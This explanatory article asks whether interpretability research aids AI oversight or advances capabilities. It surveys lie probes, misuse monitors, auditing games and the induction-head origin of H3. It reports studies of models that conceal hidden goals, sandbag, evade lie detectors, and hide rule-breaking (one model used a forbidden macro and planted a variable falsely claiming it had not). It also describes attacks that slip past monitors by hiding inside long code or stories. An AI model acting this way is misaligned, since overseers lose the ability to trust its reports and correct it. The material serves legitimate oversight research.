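# Distinguishing interpretability research that aids AI oversight from research that advances capabilities

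## What interpretability, oversight and general capability mean

Interpretability is the study of how an AI model produces its outputs, chiefly by examining the model's internal workings. Some authors call it transparency. The field exists because developers design the procedure that trains a model but do not choose what the model learns from it. Training a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces billions of numbers called weights, with no description of what they do. Interpretability researchers try to work that out, many of them in the hope of making AI safer. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that researchers have largely not tested the assumption that understanding a model leads to a safer one.

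Knowledge of how a model works can help people notice that the model is deceiving them, but it can also help a company build a stronger or cheaper model. For example, a probe might detect when a language model states something that the model itself represents as false. An auditor can run the probe before the model's release to look for lies. A developer can use the probe's scores during training as a reward for honest answers. A product team can generate several answers to a customer's question and show the one that the probe rates most likely to be true. These uses rely on much the same internal signal, but their consequences for safety and capability differ considerably.

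### Looking inside a language model

A language model splits text into short pieces, called tokens, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, the model turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called activations. Unlike the model's weights, which are fixed after training, activations change with every input, so they are the closest thing to a record of what the model is computing at a given moment.

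A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To build one that classifies sentences as true or false, they run the model on sentences whose truth they know, save the activations, and fit a formula that multiplies each activation by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the sentence is true. Training the probe does not change the language model. Bürger and colleagues did this with Llama-3-8B, a small open model, and could tell true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy using the activations of a single layer, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026).

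A high score does not prove that the probe has found truth. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann showed some truth probes fail on changes as simple as negating a sentence. Such probes may have learned some other property that happened to accompany truth in the training sentences. A working probe also does not establish that the model uses the information. For this reason, Barez and colleagues reserve the term mechanistic interpretability for work that both examines a model's internals and intervenes on them to establish cause and effect, which a probe alone does not do.

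Someone who builds a probe has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder removes that requirement. Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, possibly because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to convert the model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and to reconstruct the activations from that list. Researchers call the entries in the list features, and label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Many of the labels make sense to people, but some features may have no causal effect on what the model does.

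A circuit is a set of connected model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In one well-known example, two attention heads (components that move information between tokens) together find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that whatever followed it will come next. Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers to them. Researchers have used it to make a model refuse more or fewer requests.

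### Three uses of one probe

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built something close to the auditor's version. They look for *knowing falsehoods*, meaning statements that the model believes to be false, and avoid the word "deception", which usually implies intent. A knowing falsehood can turn out to be true if the model is mistaken. They count a model as believing something if the conversation so far contains clear evidence for it, if the model gives that answer once they remove the pressure to give a different one, or if the model could not have done well in training without absorbing it.

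They trained their probes on about 153,000 labelled conversations and tested them on AI agents, some of which were told to pursue a hidden side task during ordinary work. On one set of tests, SHADE-Arena, the probes reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen innocent one, so random guessing scores 50%. The gap widens when false alarms have to be rare. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of innocent steps, the best probe on the model Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage than a monitor built on another large model, Kimi K3. The probes also cost a fraction as much to run.

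Another of their experiments compared two models that denied having the same hidden goal, one falsely and one honestly. The text gave no way to tell the denials apart, but the probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5%. Across eight models with hidden goals, however, the probe did no better than asking the model whether it had answered truthfully and comparing the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no". The median AUROC was 90.8% for the probe and 91.3% for this much simpler check. The probe's success also depended on the role the model was playing. One model had learned to promote a fictional cloud company to enterprise customers only. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers, and almost none of the same denials to users on the free tier.

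The developer's use is riskier, because training strengthens whatever behavior scores well. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) used a lie detector to help label their training data. To simulate raters who prefer lies they don't notice, they gave a truthful answer 1 point, a detected lie −1, and an undetected lie 2. Under some settings, the models learned to evade the detector and lied in more than 85% of their answers. With a sensitive enough detector, or a strong enough penalty for drifting away from the original model, the same algorithm produced honest models.

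Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, went further and used probe scores directly as the reward. Their probes detect hallucinations (made-up facts) rather than lies. The full system, built on Gemma-3-12B-IT, hallucinated 58% less than the original model. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the model hallucinating less after training. The rest came from corrections the model made while probes kept flagging doubtful claims.

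For the product team, the simplest evidence is an experiment in *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025). Llama-3.1-8B answered trivia questions twenty times each, and 55.3% of its answers were right. A truth probe rated 80% of the answers as true, and 64.1% of those were right. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues sampled about a thousand answers per question and kept the one their probe ranked highest, for a 12% relative improvement over the model's default answer.

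It is less clear that a product team needs the model's internals for this. Gekhman and colleagues found that their probe ranked answers better than any measure based on output probabilities in all three models they tried. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), by contrast, simple measures of output confidence detected hallucinations better than probes did in every model above 410 million parameters. Steering the models along the probe's direction also did not make their answers factual. The two sets of tests used different models and tasks, and they do not settle the question.

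### Oversight, general capability and side effects

Oversight is people's ability to find out what an AI system is doing and why, and to correct or stop it. A probe that detects when the system is lying helps people find out what it is doing, but the probe improves oversight only if someone checks its warnings and has the authority to act on them.

General capability is performance across ordinary tasks such as reasoning, coding and knowledge. It includes reaching the same performance at lower cost, since a developer can spend the savings on training a larger model or running the current one more. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) use the term *capabilities externality* for a gain in general capability that arises as a side effect of safety research. For example, one method might raise a model's score on a safety test by making the model better at nearly everything,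 while another might raise the score and change nothing else. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not treat the extra capability as bad in itself. A more intelligent model avoids more mistakes but can also do more damage, so the overall effect on safety is hard to determine.

One of their examples is truthfulness, which they divide into accuracy, calibration and honesty. An accurate model gets things right, a well-calibrated model is as confident as its record warrants, and an honest model asserts only what it believes, which may be wrong. Because accuracy is part of general capability, they advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty instead. On that advice, a probe that detects lies looks like safety research, while one that detects wrong answers looks more like product development. In practice the two can overlap, because if a model represents the right answer internally but gives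 a wrong one, making it more honest also makes it more accurate.

How much such a side effect matters depends partly on timing. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for *differential technological development*, which means hastening protective technologies and delaying harmful ones. People may be unable to prevent a dangerous technology, he reasoned, but they can still influence the order in which technologies arrive. For AI, the important question is whether the means of overseeing a powerful model exist by the time somebody builds one. Hendrycks and Mazeika draw on the same idea when they ask that safety research improve safety by more than it would have improved by default. By this standard, a method may well be worth having if it speeds up oversight a lot and capability only a little. Avoiding side effects isn't enough if the method adds nothing to oversight.

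### How the dispute began

The argument about interpretability in particular took shape in 2019. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub (2019), gave his own reading of the views of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. On this reading, Olah hoped that researchers would use interpretability to audit models before release, and to give a model feedback on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer. He also hoped that developers would come to design models deliberately, knowing why they work, instead of by trial and error. A more distant hope was that people could learn from what a model knows without letting it act in the world. This list already mixes oversight with capability, since deliberate design is a way of building better models.

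Hubinger reports that Olah thought interpretability probably does speed up capabilities, but was willing to bet that the benefits outweigh the harm. The outcome depends on whether people who understand models can design better ones than automated search can. If they can, capabilities advance faster, but the field also shifts towards building systems it understands, which Olah expected to help considerably with alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend). Otherwise, interpretability doesn't speed up capabilities, and auditing is still useful. The argument is weakest in the intermediate case, where people might understand enough to build much stronger systems but too little to make them safe.

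Hendrycks and Mazeika took a more cautious position in 2022. They argued that because plenty of people already work on capability, safety researchers should measure their own contribution to it and keep that contribution small. In 2023 the debate turned to whether interpretability researchers should publish everything they find.

*Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that speeding up capabilities can mean either improving the current way of building models or discovering a new one. Its author, who claims no special expertise, expects interpretability to bring few improvements to current methods, because developers already test small changes faster than interpretability tools could guide them. The author is less confident about new methods, and imagines that a single striking result could make the rest of the field rush into interpretability in search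 of performance gains.

### Three questions that people confuse

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. One is whether a method makes the particular model it is applied to more capable. Researchers can largely answer this by testing the model on ordinary tasks before and after applying the method. The auditor's probe does not change the model's capabilities, because measuring activations changes neither the weights nor the answers. In the trivia experiment, the product team's filter made the system about nine percentage points more accurate.

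No test on the present model can show whether the knowledge will make later models stronger. Gekhman and colleagues found that models hold more factual knowledge internally than their output probabilities reveal, with an average relative gap of 40%. For 9% of the questions, a probe of the model's internal states ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model had failed to produce it in a thousand attempts. An overseer can take this as a warning that a model may hold information that questioning cannot bring out. The measurements did not make the models stronger, but a developer can use them to estimate how much accuracy could still be gained, and Gekhman and colleagues hope for research into methods that draw out such answers.

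To favor differential development, interpretability research must improve oversight more than it improves capability, counting both the present model and later ones. Judging this means comparing what overseers can do with access to the model's internals against what they could have done without it. By that comparison, the probes of Hollinsworth and colleagues add a good deal to the monitoring of agents, especially where cost and false alarms matter, but little to the detection of hidden goals if an auditor can question the model and look at its output probabilities. The balance can also change with how the probes are used. If a developer trains a model against a probe and the model learns to evade it, the model will look more honest while its overseers know less about it than before. Hollinsworth and colleagues have released their dataset and trained probes, so auditors can use them to look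 for lies and developers can use them to build a training reward.

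## How interpretability helps people oversee AI systems

People who oversee AI systems use interpretability mainly to monitor a model while customers are using it, audit a new model before release, trace the cause of a known failure, and try to predict what a model will do in a new situation. Researchers need a black-box baseline to see whether looking inside the model helps. This baseline is the best result anyone can get on the same task using only the model's inputs and outputs. A tool that only matches the baseline may still be worth having if it costs less or makes different mistakes.

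### Monitoring a deployed model

Companies that sell access to AI models want to stop customers from using them for things like cyberattacks. They can have a second language model read every conversation, but this can double the cost if the second model is about as capable as the first. A probe is far cheaper because it uses activations the main model has already computed. The company trains the probe on conversations labelled harmful or harmless, then decides how high a score must be to block the reply or trigger a closer look.

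Google uses probes like this in the public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research behind them, which dealt with requests for help in cyberattacks. The paper compares detectors by a weighted error rate that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack, because nearly all traffic is innocent. The selected probe had an error rate of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite, which were prompted to do the same job by reading the text. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as Flash. In a combined system, the probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Flash. This made fewer errors than Flash alone, although the error bars are wide.

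The average result hides some serious failures. Simple probes often average their scores over all the tokens in a prompt. When the researchers buried a harmful request in a very long prompt full of computer code, the many harmless tokens lowered the average score, and an averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks. The selected probe, which takes the highest score from any stretch of ten tokens, missed 3%. But it missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised inside a story, while Flash missed 21%.

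*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built by the company Reflection AI and trained on more than a million labelled passages, mostly from sessions in which AI agents did cybersecurity work. With each monitor set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for the language model Kimi K3 reading the text. When the probe ran on an extra chip, it slowed the main model's output by 0.6%. In a replay of attacks that had got past the main model's own safeguards, the probe reduced the share of attack attempts that succeeded unnoticed from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attackers had not known about the probe, so none of them were trying to evade it.

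The probe's lead over Kimi K3 doesn't show that activations contain information missing from the text. The probe was trained on labels from a language model that read the text and worked through a series of questions about each passage, whereas Kimi K3 got one prompt and one attempt. As Alfano and colleagues point out, a probe can beat a monitor like that without being better than the slower text-based process that labelled its training data. They did not compare the probe with a text classifier trained on the same labels, which would have been a fairer black-box baseline. The text monitors were also more accurate on single requests when false alarms had to be rare, and they interrupted fewer ordinary coding sessions (0.03% for Kimi K3 and 0.56% for the probe).

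The probe's clear advantages are that it is fast and needs little compute, and other companies use probes for the same reasons. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI's monitoring system applies activation classifiers to every token a model produces and passes anomalies to another automated stage. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes how Anthropic combines linear probes with separate classifiers to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules.

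Probes also need maintenance, because each one is fitted to the activations of a particular version of a model, and an update can change those activations. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that earlier research had not systematically tested whether probes remain reliable after routine updates. Updates are less of a problem for a text monitor, since the updated model still writes in ordinary language. Alfano and colleagues also don't know how well their probe would work against a model that was trying to evade it, especially if developers had used the probe's scores in training.

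### Auditing a model before release

A probe is useful when overseers know what they are looking for, but before a release they often don't. Researchers test which auditing methods work by playing auditing games, in which one group gives a model a hidden flaw and another tries to discover it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. They trained a Claude model to exploit the weaknesses of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. First they trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate. Then they taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model without being told what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart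 and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

This result is weaker evidence for interpretability than it looks. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that earlier successes at this task depended crucially on access to the training data. When AI agents later played the same game, a sparse autoencoder helped them only if its own training data included the documents about the fictional study. The sparse autoencoder may have been mainly a complicated way to search those documents.

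Purely black-box auditing has failed too. In another game from 2025, auditors who could use only a model's inputs and outputs failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 flawed models, since a single one gives little basis for generalizing. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the auditor. It investigated each model and then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behavior, succeeding if any was right.

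The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool. This tool uses a second language model to write the openings of many texts, then has the model under investigation continue them outside the usual chat format, where concealed information is more likely to appear in its output. The next two best tools, at 53.2% and 51.6%, also generate many varied prompts, and none of the three uses activations.

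Tools that used the models' internals had mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by between three and four percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confession. One of the clearest successes for a sparse autoencoder came when the hidden behavior was opposition to AI regulation. The agent alone found this behavior in one of 16 runs. With the sparse autoencoder, features related to AI governance and criticism of government prompted the agent to ask about policy, and it found the behavior in eight runs, compared with 15 runs with either of two black-box tools.

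Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools often produced relevant evidence that the agent then failed to use. For example, in a model that hard-codes the answers to programming tests, the sparse autoencoder picked out features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Other tools produced misleading evidence. Steering models to be more honest made them admit to misconduct they had not committed, and the agent followed these false leads, so its success rate dropped to 22.3%. The investigating model was fairly small, and a stronger one might make better use of the same evidence.

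### Putting activations into words

Some newer tools describe activations in ordinary language to make them easier to use. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, but the auditor has to think of the right question. A natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, describes activations without being asked a question.

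It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first copy, called the verbalizer, receives the activation for one token at one layer and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the original activation. If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* the reconstruction, training makes the average squared distance between them, ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖², as small as possible. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

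1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A score of 0 means the descriptions helped no more than always guessing the average, and a score of 1 means perfect reconstruction. The three Claude models tested scored between 0.6 and 0.8. The formula does not require the descriptions to be true, or even in English. To keep them readable, the researchers first train both copies on summaries of ordinary text, then penalise the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style.

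In a test on the model that exploits reward models, agents equipped with the tool identified the root cause without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably managed. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions of the model's activations that referred to known biases of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not help. The new tool made no difference when agents could search just the part of the training data that contained the fictional study, because searching for "reward model" found it almost immediately. The tool could matter most to auditors outside the company, who usually have no training data to search.

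The researchers had an advantage that a real auditor would lack, because they applied the tool to a layer where earlier work on the same model had already located a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a later layer, the descriptions mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports evidence against a common objection to such tools, that they may only be rewriting the text the model has just processed. The test used twelve models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The verbalizers had been trained on the original models, before the secret was added. Their descriptions still stated the word at 14% to 27% of positions, even though it did not appear in the prompts that asked for it.

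Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. In one case in the Mythos Preview system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests), the model had instructions not to use macros in some code. It used one anyway and added a variable indicating that it hadn't. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was thinking about how to mislead whoever graded its work, though it didn't write this in its output.

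The audits also looked for signs that a model knows it is being tested. A model that knows this may behave better than it would with real users, which makes the test misleading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted the response as showing awareness if the description of any of those tokens referred to a test. By this measure, the model showed awareness in more than 5% of responses on ten of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never mentioned being tested in its written output. Two of 50 real coding sessions (4%) also met this criterion, and both were about designing tests.

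Nobody can directly check whether the model believed it was being tested, so the researchers made changes that should affect that belief, such as rewriting test questions to sound more like real requests. The measure generally moved in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, reply that the results would look the same if the activation represented artificial wording or benchmark format rather than a belief about being tested.

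A black-box alternative would be to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue against relying on this because the question might lead the model to notice clues it had missed, and because a deceptive model might lie. These are reasonable concerns, but a direct comparison would still be useful, especially since simple questioning did as well as the probe in Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests of hidden goals.

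The same difficulty affects other system cards. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Would this change your answer?* that the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 use interpretability on questions that have no known answer, such as whether a model has negative emotions that it doesn't express. Interpretability tools are most needed for such questions, but it is also hardest to know how far to trust them there. The cards include caveats with most of their examples.

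### Tracing the cause of a known failure

When a model has already done something strange, investigators have a specific event to explain, and they can test an explanation by intervening. Šekrst and Geld illustrate this with an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features contributed to which others. In the graph, a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". To check this, the researchers suppressed the Texas feature and put one for California in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the graph had been wrong about what the feature did, the change would probably have had some other effect. However, the method takes a great deal of human work for each prompt.

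Natural language autoencoders are a quicker way to get a hypothesis. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to a message written entirely in English. In one such case, the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message. The researchers suspected that some training data paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language, and they found examples when they searched the data.

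It's less clear that they needed the tool. Karvonen and colleagues reviewed the four published cases, including this one, in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behavior. They gave Claude Opus a description of each behavior without the cause, and Opus could guess the cause every time. The people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier. Still, an investigator would do well to ask another model for ideas before examining activations.

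Karvonen and colleagues also built a system that finds the causes of strange behavior without looking inside the model. An AI agent notices an odd response, changes one thing in the prompt, and generates new responses to see whether the behavior goes away. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a function that returns random numbers, giving the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses. The original names had caused the mistake. An investigation like this costs about one or two dollars.

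The best-known failure of this kind happened in April 2025, when an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, made it flatter users to an extreme degree and encourage them to act on impulse. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford researcher Christopher Potts (2025) uses the case to argue that interpretability has not yet done much for safety. People noticed the problem from the model's behavior, found its causes through informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model). As far as is publicly known, nobody analyzed the model's circuits or activations at any stage.

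Potts, who works on interpretability himself, writes that if his livelihood depended on judging the risk from a model, he would rely in the near term on large teams trying to make the model misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioral tests to start failing as the stakes rise and the situations become more adversarial.

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, draws a different lesson from the same case in *On Optimism for Interpretability*. It points out that some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behavior was slightly off, and argues that good debugging tools might have let them trace this vague impression to a specific change inside the model. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that a tool available at the time would have found the problem. OpenAI could also have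 followed up the testers' concerns with more behavioral testing. The later language-switching case is closer to what Potts was asking for, because there the tool did lead researchers to the faulty data.

### Predicting behavior in new situations

A correct explanation of a model's behavior should help people predict what the model will do when circumstances change. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with their prompt-editing experiments. They gave an AI agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, a conversation transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked how likely the change was to alter the model's behavior. The researchers had already made the change and knew the result. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder.

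None of the three tools improved the agent's predictions for either model tested. Replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made no real difference, and neither did having another model search overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool. Three of the paper's four authors had helped develop natural language autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

The tools' information corrected some of the agents' predictions and spoiled others, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. In the code example above, a useful description would have identified the names of the inputs as the cause of the mistake. The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behavior, but hardly ever connected them. When a change to the prompt did alter the behavior, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions included the causal link in only 0.6% of cases.

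Interpretability tools do better in auditing games than on behaviors that arise naturally, possibly because planting a secret in a model tends to leave something out of place in its activations, such as a word that appears nowhere in the conversation. An auditor can find it just by looking for oddities. When a behavior arises naturally, its cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt, which doesn't stand out because the activations represent the rest of the prompt too. Success in an auditing game may therefore be weak evidence of how well a tool explains the faults of a real model.

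The study has two limits. Agents could examine activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result they were supposed to predict. They therefore could not use the kind of intervention that worked in the Dallas example. Every behavior also had a cause that someone could find by editing the prompt. Interpretability might still help where no such edit exists, though Karvonen and colleagues consider failure on these easier cases a bad sign for the harder ones.

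Researchers also trained models to predict their own behavior from the results of earlier experiments. The models improved a great deal, to about the level of Opus reading the transcript. But a different model trained on the same results predicted their behavior just as well, so the models seem to have learned from the experimental record rather than from any special access to their own internal states.

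### Readable explanations that are wrong

Sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs take effort to interpret, which reminds people that they are interpreting. People more readily believe a fluent English description, such as those a natural language autoencoder produces. Anthropic's public announcement of the tool, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), described it as turning Claude's thoughts into text. Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who has read the announcement will treat a description as testimony, or take the absence of an incriminating description as proof of innocence.

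Their main argument is that the tool's training can reward false descriptions. A description scores highly if the reconstructor can use it to identify the right activation, even if it is wrong about what the activation does. Similarly, "the house where the doctor lives" could reliably identify the right house even if the person living there were a dentist whom everybody mistook for a doctor. A high score therefore shows that the description contains enough information to find the activation, not that the description is true.

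Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions' claims about the text the model was processing, since those are easy to verify. Given a passage about Korean historical records, a description might name a source that the passage never mentions. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurred across several tokens was more likely to be true. The researchers therefore look for repeated themes and confirm important findings by other methods. But they can only check claims about the text, and nobody knows whether the same patterns hold for claims about what the model believes or intends.

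Better training may reduce the problem. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that rewards a description for how well it narrows the range of possible activations, whereas the original method rewards it only for leading to one good guess. In tests on three model families, the descriptions stayed about as useful, while false claims and bad writing grew more slowly.

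Another check is to edit a description and see whether the model's behavior changes accordingly. Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activations suggested that it planned to end the second line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and steered Opus with the difference. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. This is good evidence that the activation affects which word the model chooses. Šekrst and Geld accept that such tests show a causal connection, but point out that they don't settle whether the activation is a plan, a belief or just a tendency to produce certain words.

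The practical test of an explanation is whether overseers make better decisions with it than without it. Karvonen and colleagues found that this can depend on the reader. They trained models to explain their own behavior, then gave the explanations to other models that had to predict what the first model would do. Weaker models predicted better with the explanations, but stronger ones predicted worse because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. Apart from the 2025 game with human teams, nearly all of these tests use AI agents as readers, so it isn't clear how people would do.

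### Catching deliberate deception

Many researchers hope to eventually use interpretability to catch models that deliberately deceive people. A sufficiently capable model could tell its overseers whatever they want to hear and behave perfectly whenever it suspected a test, but faking its internal computations would presumably be much harder. On this view, behavioral tests will stop working when they matter most, and overseers will have to examine those computations.

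The argument is right about the weakness of behavioral tests, but it assumes that interpretability will be reliable enough to replace them. Current tools capture only part of what a model represents, and they make errors even on models that aren't hiding anything. Finding no signs of deception doesn't rule it out, since the signs may be in the part the tools miss. Black-box methods could also improve. Overseers can read a model's written reasoning, question several copies separately and compare their answers, or set up situations that tempt a deceptive model to reveal itself.

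An unreliable tool can still be valuable if it catches what other methods miss. The Gemini probe missed 42% of the attacks disguised inside stories, and the text monitor missed 21%. If Google flagged every request that either of them flagged, and their errors were unrelated, the two together would miss only about 9% of these attacks but raise more false alarms. If the probe missed every attack that the text monitor missed, the pair would still miss 21%, and the probe would add only speed.

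## How findings about model internals lead to better architectures and cheaper inference

Interpretability research can also help developers build better models. If researchers work out how a component does something useful, engineers can try to design one that does the same thing with less compute. If researchers find that a component is wasteful, engineers can try to correct it. The resulting model may perform better or need less compute for inference, which means running the model after training.

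This route, in its fullest form, has five steps. Researchers find a mechanism inside a trained model. Someone turns it into a diagnostic task simple enough to test on a tiny model. Engineers design a component that passes the task, then train larger models with it on ordinary text. Finally, developers either adopt the component in the models they release or ignore it. A component that passes the diagnostic task can still fail at either of the last two steps, which are the ones that matter for general capability.

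Papers on new architectures often credit interpretability, but engineers can take inspiration from a finding without depending on it. A fair test is whether they would have built the same component at about the same time without the finding. If they would not have built it, interpretability was necessary. If they would have taken longer or built something worse, it was helpful. If the component came from elsewhere and the finding only helped to explain it, interpretability did not cause the gain, even if the paper cites the finding. Nobody can run this test directly, but evidence often comes from the order of the research, earlier versions of the idea, and experiments that swap the new component for another.

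### What induction heads compute

Most language models are Transformers, an architecture built around attention. For each token, an attention head scores the earlier tokens for relevance and copies information mainly from those that score highly. This takes a lot of computation for long texts, because doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. When generating text, the model also has to keep data about every earlier token in memory, in the key-value cache.

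Induction heads, the example of a circuit given earlier, continue a pattern that has already appeared in the text. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues give the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", after which an induction head makes "sat" more likely. A head in an earlier layer copies into each token's activations a record of the token before it, so the activations for "sat" include the information that "cat" came just before. At the second "cat", a head in a later layer uses this information to locate "sat" and raise the probability that it comes next. This doesn't depend on having read about cats in training, since the heads do the same with a repeated sequence of random tokens, which Olsson and colleagues use to identify them.

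"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposes that induction heads account for most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, studied 34 Transformers over the course of training and switched off individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed in the same short stretch of training when in-context learning improved sharply, and switching them off in small models greatly reduced it. For large models, the evidence is mainly correlational. The researchers presented the work as a step towards addressing safety problems.

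### How H3 used them

Nine months later, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used these ideas to improve a rival to attention called the state space model. A state space model reads a text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size. If *u*ᵢ is the current input, *x*ᵢ the summary and *y*ᵢ the output, then

*x*ᵢ = *A x*ᵢ₋₁ + *B u*ᵢ

*y*ᵢ = *C x*ᵢ + *D u*ᵢ

Training sets the matrices *A*, *B*, *C* and *D* in a state space model. The model's summary of the text doesn't grow as the text gets longer, so long texts take far less computation than they do with attention. However, state space models were clearly worse than Transformers at language.

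Fu and colleagues looked for the reason with two small tasks. They cited Olsson and colleagues, who argued that the ability to solve such tasks explains most in-context learning. In associative recall, a model reads "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and has to answer "2". The induction head task is similar, but the model only has to recall what followed one special marker. Two existing state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did poorly on both tasks. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models lacked the ability to remember what came after a particular token or to compare tokens from different parts of the text.

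They designed a new layer, H3, to supply both. Suppose the text contains "a 3" and later another "a". One state space model inside H3 carries each token forward by a step, so that when "3" arrives, "a" is still available. A multiplication lets "3" through only if the token before it was "a". Another state space model then holds "3" in memory, and a final multiplication releases it when "a" appears again. H3 follows much the same procedure as an induction head, but its parts need less compute.

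The table gives the percentage of correct answers on each small task. It also gives the perplexity on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, for models with about 125 million parameters. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| Model | Induction head task | Associative recall | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – |
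| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

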